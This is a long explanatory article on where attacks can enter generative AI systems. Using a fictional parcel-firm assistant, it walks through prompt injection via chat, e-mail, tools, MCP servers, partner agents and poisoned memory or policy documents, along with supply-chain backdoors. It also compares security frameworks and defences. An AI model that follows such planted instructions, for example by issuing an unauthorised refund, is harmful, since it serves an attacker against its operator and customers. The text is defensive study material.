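# Entry points for attacks on generative AI systems: interfaces, supply chain, stored data and event triggers

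## How content reaches a GenAI system: the four groups of entry points

Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) models produce new text, images, sound or code. A company that offers such a model to customers usually builds ordinary software around it to take in requests, look up records, call other programs and keep logs. Much of what the model processes therefore comes from sources other than the user, such as web pages, stored documents, e-mails and the output of other programs. Each of these sources is an entry point, because anyone who can write to it can try to steer the system.

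The term "entry point" comes from ordinary software security. *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a web application guide from the software security foundation OWASP, defines entry points as the interfaces through which an attacker can interact with an application or supply it with data. In its example of a college library website, the encrypted network port is entry point 1, the login page behind it is 1.2 and the login function on that page is 1.2.1. The guide also lists who may use each entry point, from anonymous visitors to librarians. The same kind of inventory works for a GenAI system, but it is longer, and it is harder to establish who may write to each entry point.

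### What surrounds the model

A fictional parcel firm's support assistant illustrates these entry points. Private customers type into a chat window. Shops that ship in bulk send requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel for programs. Both can upload photos of damaged boxes. The firm downloaded an open-weight model for the assistant, which means the model's developer has published its trained parameters. The assistant looks up rules in a store of policy documents and keeps notes on past customers. An e-mail to the support mailbox starts it automatically. It pays refunds through an external tool and asks a partner firm's agent about parcels on the last leg of delivery.

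Orchestration code connects these parts, and a monitoring connection copies inputs and outputs to a dashboard for the firm's engineers. For each answer, the orchestration code assembles the context, which is everything the model processes to produce one output: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents, notes and tool results the code has fetched. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces many of the weaknesses of such applications to the context. Data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker can put instructions where the developer expected data.

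The policy store uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software cuts the policies into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, with similar lists for chunks of similar meaning. When a customer asks about a late parcel, a retriever converts the question in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest lists and adds their text to the context. This lets the firm update the system's information without retraining the model, an advantage Vassilev and colleagues note, but it also lets an attacker who can edit the documents do the same.

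The assistant is also an agent, meaning that the model chooses actions, the surrounding software carries them out through tools, and the results go back to the model. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as web search, e-mail or running code. The survey *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates the state until it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses. Many agents also have a memory. In *MemLineage*'s (2026) model of an agent, either the host program or the agent itself writes the memory entries, and a retrieval step later inserts some of them into the next prompt.

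The refund tool uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The application, or host, runs one or more clients, which exchange messages with servers that offer tools and data. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the July 2026 version, in which every request is self-contained and carries its own protocol version and capabilities. A server describes its tools in plain language, and the agent chooses tools based on those descriptions. The model therefore reads text written by whoever runs the server.

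The parcel firm uses the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to communicate with the partner's agent. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and its first stable specification followed in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each agent publishes an agent card, a file in a set format that lists its abilities and the address where it takes requests. Other agents use the card to find a suitable partner and hand over tasks without a human arranging the exchange. A2A does not cover what the partner's agent does internally. The firm receives an answer but cannot see the web pages, e-mails or records that the partner's agent used to compose it.

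Finally, the mailbox is an event trigger, because an arriving e-mail starts processing without a user's request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists triggers among the things a designer sets when building an agent. An e-mail that arrives at three in the morning, when nobody is watching, sets off the same chain of lookups and tool calls as one that arrives at noon.

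### Surface, boundary, injection

A system's attack surface is the set of all its entry points. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term a little more widely, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents, instead calls each interface an attack surface and so finds five in one agent. Using "attack surface" for the whole set leaves "entry point" free to mean a single channel.

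*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) claims that an agent's attack surface grows with the product of its added components rather than their sum. Nobody has measured this relationship, but the example behind it is sound. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends e-mail are each harmless alone, but together they can send files outside the organization. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make the more cautious claim that every component widens the attack surface.

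A trust boundary is a line between areas that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises that data crossing one may need to be checked or blocked. Dehghantanha's survey identifies the two that matter most for agents. The first is where outside content enters the context, and the second is where the model's output reaches something that will execute it. At the second, the survey advises engineers to treat the model as an untrusted writer of code. In the parcel firm's case, a stranger's sentence reaches the model by crossing the first boundary, and it costs the firm money only if the resulting output crosses the second.

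An attack that puts such text into the context is called a prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks by who supplies the text. In direct prompt injection, the system's user types input that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a resource that the system later reads, and the victim is often a user who did nothing unusual.

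### The four doors

*Gurple: GenAI Security for Purple Teams* (Penha, 2025), an open-access book for security staff, sorts the entry points into four groups and names each after a door. Purple teams combine the work of red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission, and blue teams, which defend it. They run known attacks against live defences to test whether the defences work. Felipe Campos Penha leads the code work stream of OWASP's red-teaming initiative for GenAI and, according to a speaker biography on Meetup, works as a senior AI engineer at Cargill.

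Gurple's *Preface* gives the reason for looking beyond the model: academic work often concentrates on model weights, steering and fine-tuning, while companies' production systems sit inside complex software with its own interfaces. Penha also separates the threat from the route by which it arrives, and the same threat can arrive by any route. The book's example is a serialized object, which is program data packed into a form that another program unpacks and, if carelessly written, executes. An attacker could send one through an API, or print it on a T-shirt and stand in front of a camera.

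Gurple's *Attack Entry Points* begins with the front door, the interfaces that take input directly. It has four members:

- API endpoints accept structured data such as form fields and thumbs-up ratings, and unstructured data such as prompts, documents, images, audio and code.
- User interfaces accept the same things, since the software turns each click or message into an API call.
- Sensors are cameras, microphones and motion detectors, to which an attacker can present a signal crafted to cause misclassification or one beyond the sensor's range.
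- Observability connections carry logs and traces out to a monitoring system, for example over the OpenTelemetry standard.

The last of these fits awkwardly, because the attacks Penha has in mind there keep defenders from seeing what is happening or steal logged conversations, without putting content into the model's context. The connection is still part of the attack surface under NIST's definition, but it becomes an entry point for content only if someone lets a model read the logs.

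One group of entry points is the supply chain, which consists of model files, system libraries, packages, container images (bundles of a program with everything it needs to run) and code on version-control platforms. An attacker who compromises one of these does not need to get past the firm's outer defences, because the firm's developers bring the component in themselves.

Data storage is the back door. Penha lists caches that hold a session's memory, databases of past conversations, vector databases for semantic search, and cloud storage with raw files. Traditional software reads from databases mostly to display the results to a person, whereas a GenAI system gives the stored text to its model as context. Machine learning also uses "backdoor" to mean a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, but that kind of backdoor comes in through the side door.

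The hidden door group has five entry points. Indirect sources are scraped websites, ingested e-mails and code under review. Agent tools can return malicious content that hijacks the agent's next steps. An attacker can use MCP to interfere with how an agent discovers tools, and can attack through A2A using the fields of the agent card or the tasks that agents exchange. Infrastructure events are file uploads that trigger indexing and messages inserted into a queue that a model processes automatically.

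This group is the least tidy of the four. Penha's full title for it is "Event-Driven & Serverless Triggers", but only the infrastructure events are strictly triggers. The examples for agent tools and for MCP are identical, and e-mail appears as both a source and a tool. The book's diagram of MCP also draws the client inside the server's box, although in the protocol the host runs the clients. This error matters to a defender because the parcel firm controls the client but may not control the server. The list is one practitioner's view of where to look, and it does not estimate how often attackers use each entry point.

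### One sentence, four routes

Suppose an attacker wants the parcel firm's assistant to accept one sentence stating that the firm has already approved a claim and that the refund should go to the attacker's account. The attacker's first step depends on who can write to each part of the system.

| Part of the assistant | Group | Who can put content there |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window, API, photo upload | Front door | Any customer |
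| Open-weight model, software packages | Side door | The publisher, or whoever takes over the publisher's account |
| Policy document store | Back door | Staff, and anyone whose documents the firm imports |
| Notes on past customers | Back door | The assistant itself, from what customers write |
| Support mailbox | Hidden door | Anyone who knows the address |
| Refund tool over MCP | Hidden door | Whoever runs the tool's server |
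| Partner firm's agent | Hidden door | The partner, and anyone whose text its agent passes on |

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types a malicious instruction into the chat window, or writes it on a cardboard box and uploads a photo. This costs nothing and the attacker can do it repeatedly, but each attempt reaches only one conversation, and the system marks it as a customer's message and logs it under an account.

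Attacking through the supply chain takes more work. The attacker might gain control of a package that supplies the template in which the assistant wraps every customer's message, and add the sentence to that template. The model would then receive it in every conversation, in the same position as the developer's own instructions. Or the attacker might publish an altered copy of the open-weight model, trained to approve refunds whenever a certain phrase appears. The sentence would then never enter the context, and a filter that inspects incoming text would find only a harmless-looking phrase. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived further fine-tuning and additional safety training.

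An attacker can also plant the sentence in stored data, where it stays until the system retrieves it. If it is in a policy document, the retriever will fetch it whenever a customer asks a question close enough in meaning, and the model will receive it as company policy. An attacker can reach the customer notes without breaking in, by mentioning the "approved claim" in an ordinary chat and hoping that the assistant saves it as a fact and reads it back in a later session. *VeriGrey* (2026), a method for testing agents, treats memory as a separate entry point because it carries malicious data from one session into later ones. The damage is limited to one customer's file if the notes are stored per customer, but it may reach every customer's conversations if the notes are shared.

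The notes also show a limit of the four groups, which is that one attack can belong to two of them. The sentence entered through the chat and later came back from storage. A defender could correctly classify the case under "chat" and inspect messages, or under "storage" and inspect what the assistant saves.

The attacker sends an e-mail containing the sentence. Its arrival in the mailbox triggers the assistant, which reads the sentence, checks the policy and may call the refund tool before an employee has opened the message. This case is hard to classify as direct or indirect injection, because the sender is a customer of sorts, but the firm set the task of answering the mail and the model receives the text as material to process. The sentence can also arrive through the refund tool, if a malicious or compromised server places it in the tool's description or in the result it returns. A third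 route is the partner's agent. If that agent has read the sentence on a web page and repeats it in a status report, the parcel firm receives it from a business partner, with no record of its origin.

After reaching the context, an attacker can do only what the permissions allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case. An organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to the agent that sorts its support tickets, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking authorisation again at each request would have stopped this spread, whichever entry point the attacker had used.

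### Kinds of evidence, and the attack success rate

A route that looks open on a diagram may be hard to use in practice, and several kinds of evidence help to assess this. Classifications such as Penha's identify where content could get in. Theoretical work offers explanations of why a model would act on that content. In laboratory experiments, researchers plant malicious content in a system they control and count the results. This allows fair comparison between models or defences, but the system is often a simplified copy of a real one. A demonstration on a deployed product proves that an attack worked on one version at one time, and the vendor may since have fixed the fault. Incident reports show that real attackers have tried an attack, but they cover only cases that somebody noticed and published. Counts of incidents, live traffic or exposed servers indicate scale, but they rise with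 the attention people pay as well as with the number of attacks.

Most of the experiments report an attack success rate, which is the number of attempts that met the study's definition of success divided by all attempts. Say that 100 e-mails with the malicious sentence reach the parcel firm's assistant. In 60 cases it drafts a reply that promises a refund, and in 25 of those it also calls the refund tool. A clerk stops 20 of these payments, so the money leaves in 5 cases. The success rate is 60%, 25% or 5%, depending on the definition of success, and three papers could each report a different one of these figures without error. Dehghantanha proposes further measures that testers can compute from an agent's records, including an Unsafe Action Rate and a Time-to-Contain, but a reader still has to check what each study counted.

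A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading. If each e-mail has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a filter that catches one copy will probably catch the next, but an attacker who learns from failures can do better than one who repeats the same attempt. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find, and that a result holds only for the time of testing. The rate also doesn't reflect how hard it was to get the content into place. A sentence that works one time in fifty is more dangerous than a poisoned policy document that works nine times in ten if anybody can e-mail the sentence but only two trusted employees can edit the document store.

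## Classifications compared: how security frameworks divide the entry points

The parcel firm's engineers could use any of half a dozen published frameworks to list their assistant's entry points, and each would produce a different list. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), a reference for translating between such frameworks, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks. Many of the differences between frameworks come from what each one sorts by. Gurple sorts by channel, the route by which content arrives. Others sort by the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities, or the part of the system under attack.

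### What each framework sorts by

Vassilev and colleagues begin with the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to disrupt the service for other users (availability), bend its output to the attacker's own purposes (integrity), obtain restricted information (privacy), or get past the owner's limits on what the system may produce (misuse). One technique can serve several goals, so their index has direct prompt injection under all four and indirect prompt injection under the first three. They also describe four capabilities that an attacker may have:

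- Training data control is the ability to insert or change some of the examples from which a model learns.
- Query access is the ability to send the model crafted queries, usually over the internet as an ordinary user.
- Resource control is the ability to change documents, web pages or other material that the model will take in while it runs.
- Model control is the ability to change the model's parameters, for instance through a public fine-tuning service or because the weights are openly available.

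The capabilities correspond more closely to entry points than the goals do, but a single capability can span several of Gurple's groups. A stranger who runs a website and an employee who edits the parcel firm's policy documents both have resource control, though the firm would defend against them quite differently. The NIST taxonomy excludes ordinary malware in a software package because Vassilev and colleagues restrict it to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. They still advise defenders to consider the full attack surface, including software, networks and storage.

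*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists eight entry points into an agent: the user's query, the system prompt, documents retrieved from a knowledge base, observations of the environment (such as a screenshot or the state of a file system), responses from tools and APIs, messages from other agents, persistent memory, and reflection output, which is the agent's own intermediate reasoning fed back as input. This list divides agent entry points more finely than Gurple's, but it omits the supply chain. Its categories also overlap. The same hostile web page is a tool response if the agent fetches its text, an environment observation if the agent views a screenshot of it, and a retrieved document if someone has indexed it in the knowledge base. The survey also counts poisoned MCP tool descriptions as tool responses, although an agent reads a description before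 it calls the tool.

What I find in few other schemes is the survey's separation of the entry point from the place where an attack takes effect.

Shahriar and colleagues describe an agent's work as a loop of eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. A memory-poisoning attack enters through a query or a write to memory, appears at retrieval, and steers action selection some turns later. An engineer who traces a wrong refund to action selection has found where the attack took effect, but still has to find where it entered.

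Dehghantanha's survey sorts entry points by pipeline stage, with entries for prompts, retrieval, tools, cloud APIs, memory and multi-agent coordination. It also has an entry for the supply chain, although that isn't a stage of the running pipeline. For most entries, the survey records how long an attack persists. Malicious text in a prompt typically lasts for the session, while a poisoned document lasts as long as it stays in the index. Attacks that cross stages are hard to sort this way. For example, an e-mail that makes an agent run a shell command enters at the prompt stage but takes effect at the tool stage. To account for such attacks, the survey traces five multi-step attack paths across the stages.

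*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts STRIDE, an older scheme of six kinds of software threat, and divides an AI system into five layers: user interface, application, model, infrastructure and data sources. It places direct prompt injection in the user interface layer, indirect injection through plugins in the application layer, and supply-chain weaknesses in infrastructure. This division suits a company whose teams are already organized by layer. However, poisoned training data appears under both infrastructure and data sources, where it is listed as contaminated public text collections. The attacks in the model layer, such as stealing a model by querying it, extract information, and the queries enter through the user interface or an API.

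OWASP's two lists mix several principles of classification. On August 3, OWASP (2026) published the current list for applications built on large language models (LLMs). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the separate list for agents in December 2025.

| No. | LLM applications (LLM01–LLM10, 2026) | Agentic applications (ASI01–ASI10) |
|---|---|---|
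| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
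| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Prompt injection is a cause, the supply chain is a channel, and disclosure of sensitive information is an effect. Misinformation needs no attacker, since a model can make something up. Excessive agency is a design fault. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes it as giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. An e-mail that gets the parcel firm's assistant to issue a refund therefore falls under LLM01 or ASI01 by its cause, ASI02 by the tool it misuses, and LLM03 by the permission that allowed the payment.

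According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP's LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and its agentic list applies once the model has tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. Many real incidents fall on the boundary, so OWASP advises reading both. A category number is also ambiguous without its year, because the 2026 edition kept the ten categories of 2025 but renumbered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. LLM03 used to mean the supply chain, and Dehghantanha's survey still uses it that way.

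MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit organisation MITRE, sorts attacks by tactic, meaning the step an attacker is trying to complete, such as gaining initial access or taking data out. Each tactic contains numbered techniques. MITRE grades a technique's maturity as feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and realized if attackers have used it in an actual incident. Dehghantanha instead grades evidence by how it was published, from A for peer-reviewed work with reproducible materials down to D for industry reports. A real attack described only in a company blog would therefore get Dehghantanha's lowest grade but could get MITRE's highest.

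In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by the attacker's objective, listing 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Chang and colleagues, who work for Cisco, also compare frameworks on seven criteria. They give their own framework a "yes" on all seven and ATLAS a "no" for coverage of multi-agent systems and tools. That "no" was either too harsh or is now out of date, because Dehghantanha matches ATLAS techniques to tool misuse and to poisoned agent memory, though none corresponds directly to malicious messages spreading from agent to agent.

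### Gurple's groups beside NIST, OWASP and ATLAS

The table below lists the nearest equivalents of each group. The ATLAS numbers come from Dehghantanha's mapping, which is conceptual rather than one-to-one, and the OWASP numbers come from the current lists.

| Gurple's group | NIST capability | OWASP LLM list | OWASP agentic list | MITRE ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front door: direct interfaces | Query access | LLM01 | ASI01 | AML.T0051.000, direct prompt injection |
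| Side door: supply chain | Model control, training data control | LLM04, LLM05 | ASI04 | AML.T0010, supply chain compromise |
| Back door: data storage | Resource control | LLM05, LLM09 | ASI06 | AML.T0070, retrieval poisoning; AML.T0080, memory and thread poisoning |
| Hidden door: indirect sources, tools, protocols, events | Resource control | LLM01 | ASI01, ASI04, ASI07 | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection |

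LLM01 and ASI01 each appear in two rows, so an incident report that gives only one of those codes doesn't show whether the text came from a customer's chat or a stranger's e-mail. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI06 as covering poisoned memory, RAG and embeddings, so a policy document that an employee edited and a note that the assistant wrote fall into the same category.

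The table omits twelve of the twenty OWASP categories because they concern missing limits, misused privileges or consequences, which can follow from content that arrived by any route. No other column has a separate equivalent for Gurple's infrastructure events. A message in a queue carries content to the model, and the other frameworks classify that content regardless of what started the processing.

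### Four cases that are hard to place

Where the groups overlap, it helps to ask who can write the content, where it is held before processing, and what triggers the processing. The table applies these questions to four difficult cases.

| Case | Who can write the content | Where it waits | What starts its processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer notes poisoned through chat | Any customer | The assistant's memory | A later conversation |
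| Malicious MCP server | The server's operator | The server | The agent's connection to the server, or its call to a tool |
| Web page that a user asks for | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | An outside website | The user's request |
| System prompt in a database | Staff and programs with write access | The firm's database | Every conversation |

The poisoned customer notes fall between chat and storage in Gurple, and they are hard to classify under NIST's framework too. The attacker has only query access, but in the later session the text works like a planted document, and the user in that session may be someone else. Shahriar and colleagues describe one such attack that needed no permission to write to the memory. By answering the first two questions, the firm's engineers would know to check both the chat and the notes. Answering the third would show them that a filter on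 the later customer's messages would miss the attack because those messages are harmless.

OWASP and Gurple classify the malicious MCP server differently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put poisoned MCP and A2A components under the supply chain, while Penha puts both protocols behind the hidden door. Both choices are defensible. The firm's developers select and connect a server much as they select a package, but an installed package stays the same until somebody updates it, whereas the operator of a remote server can rewrite a tool's description at any time. If the firm runs its own copy of the server from code it has reviewed, the publisher can change that code only through an update, so the usual supply-chain checks fit. If the operator runs the server, the firm has to treat every description and result as outside content. Even a server that isn't malicious may return text that strangers wrote,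 which widens the answer to the first question.

A carrier's web notice about delays belongs to Penha's event-driven group, but when a customer asks the assistant to read it, the customer starts the processing. If a scheduled job instead copies the notice into the policy store every night, the same people can write it, but the firm now holds a copy that remains after the page is taken off the web. A trigger is better understood as a property that any channel can have. For example, a customer uploads a photo through the user interface, and the upload may also trigger an indexing job.

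A system prompt stored in a database belongs to the back door because of its location. Shahriar and colleagues group it with the user's query as conversational input, and Gurple's chapter on the agentic list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, places malicious prompt templates under the supply chain. OWASP's hidden context exposure concerns someone reading the prompt, whereas the danger here is that someone rewrites it. Dehghantanha counts the system prompt as part of the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system.

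This last case also shows a limit of the three questions. Their answers are almost the same for the system prompt and a policy document in the same database, since staff can write both and a conversation leads the assistant to read both. But the model receives the policy only when a customer's question matches it, while it receives the system prompt every time and with the developer's authority. A reviewer should therefore also record the content's position in the context.

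The questions expose a gap in Gurple's list. Penha mentions thumbs-up ratings as an input through the front door, but no group includes training data. If the parcel firm fine-tunes its model on highly rated conversations, any customer can contribute to the training set. The conversation stays in a log until the next training run, possibly months later, and none of the assistant's live inputs would look suspicious on the day its behaviour changes.

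### A simple list as a checklist

Overlap between categories does little harm in a design review. If one engineer checks the customer notes because of the chat and another because of the storage, the firm loses a few minutes, but it may lose much more if nobody checks them. Overlap matters far more when analysts count incidents, because they may count one attack twice or put it in whichever category they thought of first.

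Security teams already use OWASP's LLM list as a coverage checklist for threat modelling and red teaming, according to Real Python. An engineer who knows little about attacks can still work through a list of channels, because the task is to identify which text reaches the model and from where. Gurple's list has eleven entries and fits on a page, unlike Cisco's 112 subtechniques.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz offer a small example of the practice. They mapped the attack surface of a test chatbot, noted that it took in untrusted customer e-mails, and then found in testing that the model followed instructions planted in one. An experienced reviewer would have suspected the e-mails without a checklist, but a checklist helps busy teams remember obvious risks. This was a single case study with one small model.

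Reviewers who rely on the list may miss channels it leaves out. Penha warns that OWASP's agentic list may soon be out of date, and the same could happen to a list of channels that names two current protocols. The three questions should stay useful longer because they don't mention any particular technology, so it makes sense to find the channels with the list and then describe each one with the questions.

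### Frequency and severity

An entry point's place in a classification doesn't measure how often attackers use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners rank prompt injection first on OWASP's LLM list, although it would miss the top ten on recorded incidents alone. MITRE's maturity grades don't measure frequency either, because a single incident is enough for a technique to be graded "realized".

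Severity depends on the particular system. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because they consider it too dependent on the application. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz calculate a risk score for each threat, R = L × I, where likelihood L and impact I each run from 1 to 5. An attack that needs great resources and has no public tools gets a likelihood of 1, and one that a beginner can carry out with automated tools gets 5. They scored the e-mail attack on their chatbot at 4 × 5 = 20 (critical) before adding defences and 2 × 5 = 10 (medium) afterwards. Their likelihood scale measures how easy an attack is, not how often it happens. They acknowledge that different assessors may reach different scores.

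Dehghantanha proposes a measure that depends less on the assessor's judgment. An engineer draws the system as a graph, with arrows from each component to those it can influence. The Privilege Escalation Distance is the number of arrows on the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action. At the parcel firm, an e-mail influences the model and the model calls the refund tool, so the distance is 2. If a clerk has to approve each refund, the distance rises to 3. The measure helps to show which entry points are closest to privileged actions, but it counts every step equally, so a clerk who approves everything adds as much distance as one who reads every claim.

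## Theory: why a model can take data for instructions, whatever the entry point

A customer's chat message, a policy document and a partner agent's report reach the parcel firm's assistant by different routes, but the model receives them all in the same form. This is why prompt injection works through so many entry points, and why engineers who want to rule it out have mostly turned to the software around the model.

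### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a customer asks in the chat where a parcel is. The orchestration code builds a list of messages and gives each a type. The firm's standing instructions are a system message, the customer's question is a user message, and the carrier's reply to the lookup is a tool result. At this stage the parts are stored in separate fields, so ordinary code can tell them apart with certainty.

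*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how software joins a model's input messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments and symbols that the model processes. Special tokens mark where each type of message begins. The model then uses a single table to convert every token into a list of numbers, so the word "refund" starts with the same numbers whether a developer or a stranger wrote it.

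From there, each position in the sequence gathers information from earlier positions, a process called attention. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split the result into two sums:

result = Σ αⱼvⱼ (trusted positions) + Σ αⱼvⱼ (untrusted positions)

Here vⱼ is the information from position j and αⱼ is the weight it receives. Nothing in the standard architecture forces the weights of untrusted positions to zero. The role labels that mark message types are tokens in the same sequence, and they affect the outcome only as far as the model has learned to use them in training.

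### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers met a similar problem in the 1990s with SQL, the language of database queries. If a program pastes whatever a customer typed as a parcel number into a line of SQL, the customer can type characters that end the number and start a new command. Parameterised queries solved this by having the program send the database a query with an empty slot and supply the value separately. The database then treats anything in the slot only as a value.

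David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a language model has no such slot, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. The nearest equivalent is StruQ, which, according to *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026), puts instructions and data into separate channels but relies on a specially trained model to follow only the instruction channel. A database separates the two when it parses a query, whereas StruQ depends on training, which can fail on an input unlike the training examples.

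The analogy with SQL injection also fails because an assistant's developer wants the data to influence what the system does. A parcel number never needs to act as a command, but a customer may reasonably ask the assistant to answer in Spanish, and a complaint about a broken vase should affect whether the firm pays a refund. The developer has to limit this influence without removing it, which no SQL developer has to do.

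### Training a model to rank its sources

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, tried to teach a model to rank instructions by their source, with system messages above user messages, and user messages above third-party content such as web pages. For instructions that fit the developer's aims, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

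The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted more attacks, including kinds it had not been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues simplified one hard case by assuming that the model should ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. Researchers have since refined the approach, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five levels.

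It is harder to establish whether models learn to recognise the source of a text or only familiar attacks. To test this, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal numbers which role's markers had been used. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool results.

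In all four models tested, the probe gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text and no more than 20% for tool results, despite their tool label. The style of the text thus influenced the models' internal state more than the label did. Planted commands also succeeded more often when the probe classified them as user text, which suggests that this internal state affects behaviour. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

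Pant and colleagues go further and argue that no model of this kind can offer a guarantee. Their starting point is a standard result about telling two sources apart. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns inside the model and 1 if the patterns never overlap. A TV of 0.98 would still mean an error in 1% of cases. They add that a finite training set cannot certify correct behaviour for the unlimited ways of encoding the same content.

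The argument depends heavily on the claim that the patterns overlap. The overlap is obvious for single words, but a model processes words in context, where Pant and colleagues assume it. Ye's probes support the assumption for four models but don't prove it for all models. Even if the conclusion holds, a model that lacks a guarantee could still fail very rarely. The conclusion also doesn't cover systems in which a separate program authorises the tool calls, or in which trusted and untrusted text pass through separate encoders.

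### A label can be wrong

Even if a model obeyed every label perfectly, its safety would depend on the labels being correct. A label is the message type the software assigns to a text, and it may not match the text's provenance, which is where the text actually came from. He et al. compare a text's privilege level when it first enters an agent with its level when the software builds a later context. If the later level is higher, the text has gained privilege.

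Suppose the parcel firm's orchestration code summarises a customer's earlier chats and adds the summary to the system prompt to give the assistant background on the customer. A sentence the customer typed last week about an approved refund would then carry the developer's authority. Training the model to rank system text first more reliably would make this worse, because the model would follow the sentence more faithfully. He et al. found that the software of all six coding agents they tested could promote outside text to a higher level of authority. The remedy is to keep a record of each text's origin outside the token sequence, where ordinary code can check it.

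### The confused deputy and the Rule of Two

A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. For example, a stranger who cannot issue refunds at the parcel firm could send an e-mail that tricks the assistant into issuing one. Developers can usually fix the underlying flaw in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage instead. Dehghantanha's survey likewise tells operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

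David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's e-mail could then do only what the stranger may do. This is safe, but the assistant could never pay a refund by e-mail unless some other component made the decision.

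Willison also coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs a way to get text in, something worth taking and a way to send it out, so removing any one of these stops the theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule that also covers harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

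- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, which usually means a person's approval. Meta's example is an e-mail assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its owner with a spam message. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or have a person check each draft to an unfamiliar recipient. The parcel firm's assistant has all three properties whenever it answers e-mail in the support mailbox, so by this rule a clerk should approve its refunds.

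The rule is easy to apply but coarse. Meta acknowledges that a person may confirm a warning without reading it. Counting capabilities also doesn't show which uses are legitimate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a lapsing software subscription and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within its limits, but nobody gave it the job of signing contracts. OpenAI therefore recommends tying an agent's authority to its task and never letting untrusted content authorise a consequential action by itself.

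### Designs that settle the plan before reading the data

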